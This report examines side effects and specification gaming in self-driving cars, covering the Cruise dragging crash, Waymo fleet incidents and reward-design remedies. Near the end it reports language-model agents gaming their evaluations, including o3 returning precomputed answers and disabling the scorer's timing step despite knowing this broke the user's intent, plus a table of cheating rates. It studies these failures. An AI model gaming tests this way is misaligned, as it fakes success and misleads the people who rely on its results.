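The worst thing the car itself did came after it had stopped. A stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash, so engineers give a driverless car a rule for reaching what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", which often means pulling over to the side of the road. Koopman notes that the name is misleading, because the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the least risky option available.

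Cruise's software chose its response based on how severe it judged a collision to be, which depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. It should have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one and stayed there. But it mistook the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to make an "outermost lane stop" by moving to the edge of the road.

The front bumper hit the woman, but the software classified the impact as a side collision. She was so close to the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar, leaving only a raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. The collision software used its latest estimate of her position, which wrongly placed her beside the car.

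A second error then made the car move again. It was already in the outermost lane and could not pull over any further, but somebody had mislabelled the lane's edge on the map, and the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. The car therefore drove off a twentieth of a second after stopping, at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the collision, when the car was already pulling over.

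A camera on the left of the car could see the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not recognize or track them. Her body made the left rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the car stopped because the software treated this as a fault in the car. Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop, so without the apparent fault, the car might have dragged her five times as far.

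Better recognition of pedestrians would not have been enough to prevent this. Exponent found that the collision software treated everything except motor vehicles as a possible person, so its failure to classify the woman consistently did not affect what the car did next. The software responded as if the side of the car might have hit a person, and the rule still required it to drive on. Exponent identifies the mistaken detection of a side impact as the root cause. That is fair, but the rule was also dangerous, because someone hit by the side of a car can end up under its wheels.

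The rule's target was to get a car out of traffic after a minor collision, and it included no check for a person underneath. Suppose that standing in the lane for another minute counts as 1 point of harm, from added danger and delay, and that dragging a person counts as 10,000. The car should then wait unless the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 10,000. No software could establish that within a twentieth of a second of hitting what might be a pedestrian. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote assistant's permission to move.

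Hours after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the fleet's overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Five weeks later, Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA (2023), the defect could make a car try to pull over after a crash, which might cause further injury or another crash.

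The crash was partly a failure in unfamiliar conditions and partly a side effect of a rule about traffic. Cruise had not prepared its software for a person trapped under the car. The software did have a response for hitting a person, but that response did not account for what might happen if the person was still there. The pull-over did roughly what the rule required, but it was not a clean case of gaming because any reasonable objective for a driverless car penalizes injuring a pedestrian.

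Cruise's managers also pursued a narrow target in the hours that followed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that they became fixated on correcting early news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the whole crash. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but the company kept telling reporters that its car had stopped immediately after the impact. Cruise tried to show regulators the full video but did not mention the dragging in its first briefings with them, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that managers had meant to deceive regulators, though it did not interview any of them.

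### When many cars do the same reasonable thing

Robotaxis can also cause trouble without hitting anyone. Koopman mentions that Cruise's relations with San Francisco were already tense before the crash because its cars had interfered with emergency crews and held up traffic. That August, a Cruise car had also collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger. The state then asked the company to scale back its operations.

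San Francisco's fire department reported 55 cases of robotaxis getting in its crews' way from the start of 2023 to early August. Some cars stopped in front of fire engines or drove into emergency scenes. The count comes from firefighters' own reports and doesn't include how long each delay lasted or how many emergencies the cars passed without trouble. Stopping when something unusual is happening is often the safest choice for a single car, but it can delay a fire engine that someone is waiting for.

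Other effects appeared only because many cars with the same software gathered in one place. In October 2021, the TV station KPIX reported that Waymo test cars kept driving into a dead-end section of 15th Avenue in San Francisco, turning round and leaving again. Residents counted up to 50 a day. Waymo said the cars had to turn back because signs restricted through traffic on the next street. Each car was obeying the rules, and a single visit would have bothered nobody, but a route planner that scores one trip at a time cannot account for the combined traffic.

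NBC Bay Area reported that in the summer of 2024, Waymo's cars woke people living near a San Francisco parking lot by honking at one another, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo had programmed the cars to honk when another vehicle reversed towards them, which can prevent a minor collision on an ordinary street. In a lot full of robotaxis parking and leaving, the cars kept setting off each other's horns. The company changed the software.

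The most disruptive case came during the power cut of 20 December 2025, which affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Stalled Waymo cars blocked intersections, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to check their interpretation of the situation, and so many sent requests at once that the replies were delayed.

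Suppose 20 assistants each answer one request a minute from cars that need help. If ten requests arrive per minute, no car waits long. If 60 arrive per minute, the queue grows by 40 every minute and reaches 400 cars after ten minutes. The last car will then wait 20 minutes for an answer, probably while stopped in an intersection. Asking for help makes a car safer, but it also adds to the wait for other cars.

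The companies don't publish the objectives involved, so the answers in this table are inferences from how the cars behaved.

| Observed effect | Did the car do well on its objective? | Did the objective count the harm? | Was the car prepared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructed fire crews | Often, if stopping counts as safe | Probably not in full | Partly, since emergency scenes vary |
| Trips into a dead end | Yes | No | Yes |
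| Honking at night | Yes | No | Not for a lot full of similar cars |
| Stalling in the power cut | No, because trips failed | Only partly, as a delay | For one dark light, but not for hundreds at once |

Of the four cases, the dead-end street is the clearest side effect and one of the least harmful. The honking is nearly as clear, although Waymo could reasonably say that it designed the horn for streets and not for its own parking lot. The problems during the power cut came mainly from a failure to prepare for an outage of that scale. None of the four is a good example of specification gaming, because the cars were not being rewarded for something their designers had specified badly.

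### Driving slowly to avoid paying for parking

A driverless car can harm a street and the people on it even when its software works correctly and its owner has given it a clear objective, such as keeping costs down. Adam Millard-Ball examined this possibility in *The Autonomous Vehicle Parking Problem* (2019). After dropping off its owner, a driverless car can go home, find free parking further away or drive around until the owner needs it, instead of parking nearby.

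Suppose parking costs $3 an hour and driving costs 20 cents a mile. Cruising at 20 mph costs $4 an hour, so parking is cheaper. At 5 mph, cruising costs only $1 an hour, and the owner saves $2 an hour by keeping the car on the road. Cruising is cheaper than parking at any speed below 15 mph, so each owner gains when the car moves slowly, including when other cars hold it up. Millard-Ball uses game theory to show that such cars would have an incentive to create congestion together, without any explicit agreement between their owners.

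Using this reasoning, a traffic simulation and data from downtown San Francisco, he estimated that driverless cars could more than double vehicle travel to, from and within dense city centres. Cheaper parking would attract new trips, and cars would make existing trips longer by driving to distant spaces or circling.

By the three questions, this would be a pure side effect. The cars would do well on their objective, which would leave out the delay to everybody else, and the streets would be familiar. But this is a prediction from a model of privately owned cars, and nobody has observed it on real streets. Robotaxi companies face different incentives, because a car stuck in traffic of its own making can't reach its next passenger quickly. At least one company had found it worthwhile to park its cars, since the honking cars of 2024 were in a parking lot.

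Some experimental evidence suggests that people would travel more if they did not have to drive. In *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Harb and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a week with up to 60 hours of free chauffeur service per household. The chauffeur stood in for a self-driving car and could run errands or collect family members without the owner on board. Vehicle travel was 83 per cent higher that week than in the weeks before and after, with more long trips and more evening trips. A substantial share of the distance was driven with no participant in the car.

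The participants did travel more, but they used chauffeurs, not driverless cars, and the congestion that such travel might cause across a city remains an extrapolation. They knew the service would end after a week, so they may have saved up errands for it or taken trips for fun, and they did not pay for the chauffeur's time. With only 13 people, a few enthusiastic users could also have raised the average a lot. Travel seems likely to increase if private driverless cars become cheap, but 83 per cent is a poor estimate of the increase.

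## Which remedies work, and where do they stop working?

Much of the harm to people outside the car came from objectives that left something out, or from rules that suited most situations but not the one the car was in. Researchers have tried to fix such objectives by rewriting them, by training systems to treat them as uncertain, and by penalizing unplanned effects. These methods address the cause, but few have been used outside simulators. Companies rely more on fixed rules, human helpers and restrictions on where their cars drive, which mostly limit the harm from a bad objective without correcting it.

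### A reward with fewer loopholes

Under the Roach reward, a car could collect points for as long as it waited at red lights. The simpler reward that Jaeger and colleagues designed has no such endless supply. At each step the car receives

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T,

where RC is the percentage of the route it completed in that step. Each p is a factor for a minor infraction, such as speeding. It equals 1 while the car obeys the rule and less while it doesn't. A major infraction ends the run, and T deducts one more point if that infraction was a collision or running a red light. A route holds only 100 points in total, so a car can't do better by repeating something.

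The reward also doesn't specify how the policy should drive. Roach, by contrast, uses handwritten rules to calculate the "right" speed and position at each moment, and a policy loses points for departing from those values even where the rules are wrong.

On 36 short routes in the CARLA simulator, the new policy had a driving score of 64, compared with 22 for Roach and 7 for Think2Drive, another system trained by trial and error. It hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did. But PDM-Lite, the rule-based program that reads hazards directly from the simulator, scored 73. On nuPlan, the benchmark built from real streets, a rule-based planner also scored slightly higher than the new policy, 92.1 to 90.6, in traffic that reacts to the car.

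The researchers had to change the reward for nuPlan. Runs there always last 15 seconds, so a car that finished its route early could crash without losing any reward. They added a small bonus for every further moment the run continued.

The simple reward still fails the check that Knox and colleagues proposed, which compares crashing with staying parked. Staying parked earns 0, crashing halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 and finishing earns 100. A crash after 90 per cent of the route earns only 11 points less than finishing. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty T small on purpose, because a large one would teach an agent early in training not to drive. Their design therefore removes loopholes but leaves the penalty for a crash far below what anyone would accept on a real road.

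The policy also received exact positions instead of camera images, and the tests took place in towns it had trained in. Its two main failures were missing motorway exits and getting hit from behind in scenes where another car ran a red light. CARLA counts the rear-end collisions as the policy's fault, which seems harsh.

### Repairing a reward by comparing drives

A designer who has written a flawed reward could keep it and correct only the parts that go wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this with Preference-Based Reward Repair. The algorithm trains a policy on the written reward and pairs its drives with drives from a reference policy, such as a network that copies a few human drivers. Someone picks the better drive in each pair. The algorithm learns a correction from these choices,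 adds it to the written reward, trains a new policy on the sum and repeats.

To learn from the answers, the algorithm needs a formula that links rewards to choices. It uses a standard one, in which the chance that a person prefers drive A to drive B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))),

where R is the total reward of a drive. In the earlier ramp example, average speed was 81 km/h when the car stayed on the ramp and 78 km/h when it merged. If each km/h is worth one point, the written reward predicts that people will prefer staying about 95 per cent of the time. If they consistently prefer merging, something has to change, and a correction of −6 points for staying would reverse the prediction.

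Adding 6 points to merging would fit the answers just as well. The researchers made the algorithm favour the deduction because reward hacking usually comes from a reward that scores something bad too highly. The algorithm also tends to leave the reward unchanged on pairs it already ranked correctly. Both tendencies fade over the rounds, in case the written reward has some other kind of flaw.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on several of the flawed rewards from Pan and colleagues' experiments. The repaired rewards produced better policies than the reference policy in every task, usually with far fewer comparisons than other methods needed. The weakest result was on the ramp task, where the method only matched the best alternative, one that ignored the written reward and learned a new one from comparisons.

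A program stood in for human judges and compared the drives using the true reward, with some random error, because collecting enough expert judgements would have been too expensive. A human judge would have to watch all 300 steps of a run and notice that the smooth traffic on the highway depended on a car stuck on the ramp. Someone who watched only the highway might well choose the wrong run, and the algorithm would then learn the flaw it was meant to remove.

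A repaired reward can also have flaws that appear only with more training. When the researchers trained policies for longer on the repaired rewards, the traffic policies stayed as good or improved, but performance in the blood-glucose task eventually got worse.

### Staying close to ordinary driving

Designers may not know what is wrong with a reward, but they often have a policy that behaves acceptably, such as a model of human driving. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to this base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true goal when the base policy drives. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy.

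This definition is more practical than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which nearly every driving reward is hackable, because it sets a minimum standard. A policy that improves on human driving by less than it could have is disappointing, but it doesn't count as hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest penalizing the new policy for departing from the base policy. The usual penalty compares actions, such as how hard each policy would brake in the same situation. Theirs compares how often each policy gets into a situation and takes a given action there. This directly captures the effect of braking slightly more at every step, which can leave a car standing on the ramp, where human drivers hardly ever stop.

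In the ramp task, training on the proxy with the new penalty gave a true reward of −1,150, achieving about 84 per cent of the improvement over human-like driving that training on the true reward did. The usual penalty on actions gave −1,330, or 70 per cent, so either penalty was enough to prevent reward hacking. The new penalty mattered more in the blood-glucose and pandemic simulations, where the penalty on actions gave no improvement over the base policy.

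However, these results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward. Someone who could measure the true reward in practice would not need a proxy. If the penalty is too weak, the car may block the ramp, and if it is too strong, the car learns almost nothing new.

Liu and colleagues instead prepare for the worst true goal that is consistent with the proxy. For each policy, an imaginary opponent looks through all the rewards that have a chosen correlation r with the proxy under base-policy driving. It picks the one on which the policy does worst. Training then searches for the policy whose worst result is best:

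max over policies π, min over rewards R, of J(π, R).

The opponent's choice has an exact solution, which gives the bound from the section on simulated agents. Suppose a policy gains 1 standard deviation on the proxy and χ², its departure from the base policy, is 2. If r is 0.9, the policy gains at least 0.46 standard deviations on the true goal. If r is 0.3, the bound is −0.65, so the policy could be worse than the base policy.

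Nobody can measure r without knowing the true goal. For the traffic task, Liu and colleagues set r to 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case result of the values they tried. Their policies had better worst cases than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and did about as well on the true reward. But the comparison excludes runs that entered situations the base policy never visited, where the opponent could make the reward arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues report the frequency of these runs separately.

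They also tested a version that assumes the true goal is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as commute time, acceleration and the gap to the car in front. This version identifies the weights under which a policy would perform worst, so designers know which part of the reward to inspect. It lost some of its advantage when the true goal included a quantity missing from the list, as is usual with side effects.

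Keeping a robotaxi close to human driving would rule out circling the block all afternoon. It would also discourage useful manoeuvres that people rarely perform, such as reversing out of a flooded street, and preserve bad habits common among drivers, including rolling through stop signs.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers write a reward with particular places in mind, and the reward is poor evidence of what they want anywhere else. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to cross only dirt and grass on its way to a target, and gives it 1 point for the target, 0.1 for each square of dirt and −0.2 for each square of grass. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, but 5 per cent of the test map is lava.

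The method assumes that designers are reasonably good at their job in the setting they know:

P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training).

The number β represents how competent the designer is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from the written reward which goals the designer may have had. On a map without lava, a goal that punishes lava and a goal that rewards it lead to the same behaviour, so the written reward doesn't help the robot tell which one the designer had. The robot therefore doesn't know the value of lava, though it is fairly certain of the values of dirt and grass.

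Suppose the robot can choose between two routes. One crosses eight squares of dirt and two of lava, and the other crosses seven of dirt and three of grass. The table shows each route's score, including the points for reaching the target, for three possible values of a lava square. The routes and lava values are invented.

| Value of a lava square | Route through lava | Route over grass |
|---|---|---|
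| −5 | −8.2 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| +5 | 11.8 | 1.1 |

A robot that takes the reward literally counts lava as zero, so it scores the route through the lava at 1.8 and the route over the grass at 1.1, and drives through the lava. Averaging over the three possibilities also gives the lava route 1.8, so uncertainty alone doesn't change the robot's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot judge each route by its worst case, which is −8.2 through the lava and 1.1 over the grass, so it takes the grass.

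In small grid worlds, this reliably kept the robot out of the lava when its inputs identified each type of terrain. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. A car whose software labels a flooded underpass as wet asphalt has the same problem, since it can't be cautious about a hazard it has classified as something familiar.

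The method also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as, in the researchers' example, an unexpected pot of gold. For a robotaxi, the equivalent is a harmless oddity, such as a street covered in confetti. In the earlier example with the longer tail, a fleet still met something new about 300 times a week after 271 million miles. If a car stopped each time, the fleet would block a street about 300 times a week.

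*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) raises the more basic objection that inverse reward design assumes the written reward can be trusted in the training environment. The follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps that assumption. The assumption fails on the ramp, where average speed was the wrong target even on the road used for training. Inverse reward design is therefore more a remedy for unfamiliar conditions than for gaming.

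### Charging for side effects

Krakovna and colleagues want an agent to avoid damage that its designers never thought of. They subtract a penalty, β × d, from the reward, where d measures how much the agent has changed the world compared with some baseline. Their measure, relative reachability, counts the situations that the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R_baseline(s) − R_now(s), 0).

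N is the number of possible situations. R(s) is how easily the agent could still reach situation s, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (easily).

Suppose a room has ten possible arrangements, five of them with an intact vase. Breaking the vase puts those five out of reach, so d is 0.5. If β is 10, the penalty is 5 points, which is enough to make a robot walk round the vase when the detour loses it 1 point. The same penalty would not stop a robot from breaking eggs if it earns 50 points for making an omelette. The penalty applies to both vases and eggs without the designers having to mention either.

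*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to earn a set of additional rewards. These rewards can be random. Wedging a crate into a corner makes many rewards harder to earn, so a few random ones are enough for the penalty to reflect the damage. Five were enough in the grid-world experiments.

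Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses. If they penalized only losses, an agent could disable its off switch without penalty, because it can achieve more if it keeps running.

### On a moving road, doing nothing is a crash

Both methods need a baseline, and the obvious choices cause problems. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent tries to prevent all change, including change caused by other people. In one experiment, an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

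If the baseline is the world as it would have been without the agent, the agent may undo its own good work. In another experiment, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent.

The version that worked best in both papers compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Doing nothing is harmless in a grid world, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that in a car on a winding road it means a crash. The crash would also spill the passenger's coffee, so the car would not be penalized for spilling it while driving.

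The formula gives this result because almost nothing is reachable from a wreck, so R_baseline and every term in the sum are close to 0. Any action that leaves the car in better shape than a wreck therefore incurs almost no penalty, even if it forces a cyclist onto the verge. Attainable utility preservation would instead penalise steering round the bend, because steering keeps the car able to do almost everything, which is a huge change compared with a wreck.

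A baseline such as "keep following the road" would solve the coffee problem, but someone has to define it separately for each task. It would not help the robotaxi that has stopped in front of a fire engine. For a stationary car, doing nothing means staying where it is, so it could block the street for an hour without any penalty, even though blocking streets is the best-documented side effect of robotaxis.

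The calculations are also far too large for a street. Exact relative reachability compares every possible situation with every other, and twenty yes-or-no facts about a street make about a million situations and a trillion pairs. *Be Considerate* (2021) cites a simpler version of attainable utility preservation that used only one additional reward and worked in SafeLife, a more complicated test environment. But SafeLife is still far less complex than traffic.

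*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds that the original method has no principled way to set the penalty's strength and no guarantee about how often harm will occur. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent never reached its goal when that strength was above 1, the equivalent of a taxi never leaving the depot.

### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

A weighted sum lets many small gains make up for a serious harm, as in the highway reward where 40 overtakes offset a collision. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi and colleagues (2019) rank rules instead of weighting them. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If avoiding collisions ranks above overtaking, no number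 of overtakes can make up for a collision.

Suppose a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid line that cars may not cross, and the road ahead is clear. A robotaxi can wait ten minutes for the driver to return or cross the line and pass in ten seconds. Neither choice hurts anyone. If obeying the line ranks above avoiding delay, the car will wait, even for an hour. With the order reversed, it will cross the line to save even a second.

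A rulebook may also leave the two rules unranked, which gives neither priority. A company can add a ranking later, for example to suit local customs, without overturning existing ones. Ranking rules makes disagreements visible, since people can argue more easily about whether one rule should outrank another than about whether a weight should be 0.3 or 0.4.

Waymo made this kind of change in its school-bus recall, when it ranked staying stopped for a school bus above clearing the way for other vehicles. A correct ranking still fails if the car's information is wrong, as happened in the later Austin case.

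Strict ranking also handles small risks badly. If avoiding injury always comes first, a car should wait an hour to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of hurting somebody, and it would hardly ever set off. Designers can tell it to ignore risks below some threshold, but choosing that threshold is much the same decision as choosing a weight.

### How large is a safe gap?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets limits that a planner must respect whatever its objective. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS turns common-sense duties into formulas. A car must keep a safe distance, not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give, be careful where its view is limited, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

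The formula for the distance to the car in front assumes a bad moment. The front car brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes only moderately. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B.

Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

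Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 m/s before it starts braking. It then needs another 441/8 = 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 400/16 = 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which is close to the two-second gap that driving instructors teach.

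The answer depends heavily on the assumed response time and braking:

| Response time | Rear car's braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 56.5 m |

In city traffic, other drivers will keep moving into a 56-metre gap, while a 13-metre gap leaves the car relying on emergency braking and dry tarmac. The formula can't be used to choose between them, because the choice depends on how much delay people will accept for added safety. Designers face the same trade-off when they weigh travel time against crashes in a reward function.

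The short gaps also depend on the front car braking normally. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops within 2 metres, a car following 22 metres behind has 24 metres to stop. On the assumptions above, the following car needs about 38 metres even when braking at 8 m/s², so it would hit the wreck at around 15 m/s. Under RSS, the following car would not be at fault, because no reasonable driver expects the car ahead to stop dead.

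This is what the "responsibility" in the name means. A car that follows the rules should never cause a crash, as the rules define cause, but it can still be in one. The definition is more useful to insurers and courts for assigning blame than it is for protecting a pedestrian whom another driver has knocked into the car's path.

RSS also takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly predicted that Elaine Herzberg would stand still or move along the next lane, and even a correct formula using those predictions would not have detected the danger until very late. The duty to take care where the view is limited requires engineers to assume how fast a child might run out from behind a parked van. If they assume a sprint, the car crawls down every residential street, but if they assume a walk, it may not stop in time.

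### Fewer roads and human helpers

A company that can't fix its software quickly can keep its cars away from the places where the fault matters. This is the fastest remedy here for a problem that nobody understands yet. When Waymo withdrew from freeways, the change took effect immediately, and nobody had to know first whether the planner or the perception software was at fault.

Restricting the operating domain works best for hazards in fixed locations, such as freeways. Floodwater, a rolling roadblock or a police officer directing traffic by hand can appear on any street, so the company has to forecast them or the car has to recognize them when it reaches them. The second option brings back the original difficulty, because a car that fails to recognize a flood will also fail to recognize that it has left its operating domain. Restricting the domain also prevents engineers from gaining driverless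 experience on the roads that caused the trouble.

Remote assistants can handle some of the cases that maps can't. Suppose a fleet's software flags 200 stopped school buses as uncertain. If it would get 60 of them wrong on its own, and assistants are wrong once in 100, asking for help cuts those errors from 60 to 2. But this only works when the software flags its uncertainty, so assistants can't help if it classifies a school bus as a parked lorry with high confidence.

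Human helpers also need time to respond. They have enough when a car is beside a stopped bus, but not in the last second before a collision. Many cars can request help at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. Human help therefore suits rare, slow problems that affect one car at a time.

### When the specification is the hazard

ISO 26262, a long-standing car industry standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. It applies poorly to the Tempe and San Francisco crashes because Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking worked as designed, and Cruise's car pulled over as it was programmed to do after a side impact.

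ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that remain when nothing has broken. It attributes them to performance limits, such as a camera that can't see in fog, and to insufficient specifications, where the car does what its designers wrote down and that turns out to be dangerous. An incomplete objective is therefore a safety defect, even if the software carries it out perfectly.

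Under the standard, engineers look for conditions that could trigger such hazards and sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are dangerous. They can address a known danger by changing the function or restricting its use. They also have to search for unknown dangers and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Applying this process to Cruise's rule should have led someone to ask what happens if the person the car has hit is still underneath it.

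But a standard can only require companies to search for unknown, dangerous scenarios. A company can follow the process carefully and still fail to think of the right question. These scenarios are also called the long tail, and engineers have no reliable way to count them.

### Which of these run in real cars?

Every large robotaxi service uses restricted operating domains and remote assistance. Waymo's cars also have a separate software layer that checks each planned path, although the company has not published the rules for these checks. Car companies and their suppliers use ISO 21448 during development, so it influences the design of deployed cars but does not run in them.

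Formal rules have also been used on the road. Mobileye says it builds RSS into the driving policy of SuperVision, a driver-assistance system in cars now on sale, which a human still supervises. Censi and colleagues wrote that they used rulebooks on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, which later became part of the robotaxi company Motional. Those were test vehicles, and using rulebooks on them is weaker evidence than a published safety record would be.

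The published evidence for the other methods comes from simulation. Jaeger and colleagues' reward has been used only with simulated cars. The reward repair and the two methods based on correlated proxies have been used to control simulated traffic on a ramp, while inverse reward design and the penalties for side effects have been tested almost only in small artificial environments. Companies may use similar methods without publishing them. Several developers combine imitation with reinforcement learning, which may also keep a policy fairly close to human driving, but without the guarantees that Laidlaw and colleagues or Liu and colleagues derived.

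## Do driving failures tell us anything about the alignment of other AI systems?

Inverse reward design came out of a worry about AI in general. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped develop the method, explains that worry in *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and let it find a way to achieve it. Russell argues that this gets more dangerous as machines get more capable, because nobody can write down everything they care about. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Self-driving cars are one of the few sources of evidence about alignment outside a laboratory, because they have driven among the public for years.

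### From cars to AI in general

An argument from driving to other AI systems needs four steps:

1. Any objective leaves out some of what people want.
2. A system that optimizes the objective will exploit what it leaves out, or ignore it.
3. The real world contains more of these omissions than any test does.
4. So a capable system in an open setting will cause harm that its designers did not intend.

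The evidence that objectives leave things out is very good. All ten of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues studied closely lacked something people care about in a drive, and imitation learning brings in human habits that nobody chose. Other AI systems have the same difficulty. Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that developers of language models use passing tests as a proxy for working code, and users' ratings as a proxy for a helpful conversation.

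Driving provides stronger evidence that AI systems ignore what their objectives leave out than that they exploit those omissions. Simulated cars did exploit their objectives, most clearly by stopping on the ramp. On public roads, the Waymo cars that kept turning round in a dead-end street were ignoring the residents, and the recalls contain no good example of a robotaxi gaming its objective. Some gaming could have gone unnoticed, because companies keep their objectives private. But the available evidence from driving that AI systems exploit loopholes comes from simulators, and from the engineers who stopped their own cars early to win a competition.

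The claim about the real world holds up well, as the floods and rolling roadblocks of 2026 showed. But it would also hold for a car with a perfect objective, which could still misjudge something it had never encountered, so these incidents are weak evidence about objectives.

Driving failures support the modest conclusion that other AI systems will cause some unintended harm. Waymo's cars do, even though they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This would be a reason for alarm only if the harm were also severe or hard to stop. Driving failures don't show that, because a car can hurt only the people near it and a company can take its whole fleet off the road in a day.

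### Would more skill solve the problem?

The main objection to the argument is that most road failures are lapses, in which the software misread a sign, a flood or a pedestrian. A more skilful system would make fewer such mistakes. Gaming can increase with skill, as it did on the ramp, where only the larger networks found the loophole. If so, a record made up mostly of lapses is a poor guide to what happens as AI improves.

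Suppose a system fails 100 times in a million tasks, 90 times through lapses and 10 times by gaming its objective. The next version has a tenth as many lapses but games its objective twice as often, so it fails 29 times, 9 through lapses and 20 by gaming. Total failures have fallen by 71 per cent, but the more worrying kind has doubled.

The objection is largely right about the road record, though recognizing people better would not have corrected Cruise's rule for pulling over after a crash. But nobody can learn from robotaxis how specification gaming changes with skill, because their record contains hardly any of it. Language-model agents are better evidence. They write code, run programs and browse the web to complete tasks with many steps, and developers train them by trial and error on tasks that a program can score.

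### Agents that know they are cheating

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports tests of OpenAI's model o3. In one test, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure the running time, so the program appeared to be almost infinitely fast. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

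That answer matters for the objection about skill because it shows that a better grasp of people's intentions does not guarantee that a system will stop gaming. As METR notes, the agent that drove its boat in circles had no general knowledge of races and could not have known what its designers wanted. o3 gamed its task even though it understood what people wanted.

How often it did so depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in about 30 per cent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, it occurred in every run. The rate was likely higher on RE-Bench partly because the model could read the whole scoring function, and its tasks may also have been harder.

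Asking the model not to cheat made little difference. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of 20 runs. The figure was still 80 per cent with "Please do not cheat" added to the prompt, and 95 per cent with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. The 15-point difference is only three runs, so the second request may not have made things worse, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. People who took METR's tests could earn money for a high score, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

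Newer AI models still game their specifications. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about advanced AI, collects results from 2026, including work by the coding-tool company Cursor and the research group Transluce. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the rate of specification gaming on long tasks.

| Measured by | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
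| METR | Cheating in apparently successful runs on tasks that take people over 8 hours | At least 16% |
| METR | Attempts to cheat by Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding programs | About 80% |
| Cursor | Successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, on a coding test, that it had looked up | 63% |
| Transluce | Severe misconduct in coding sessions with real users | Nearly 2% |

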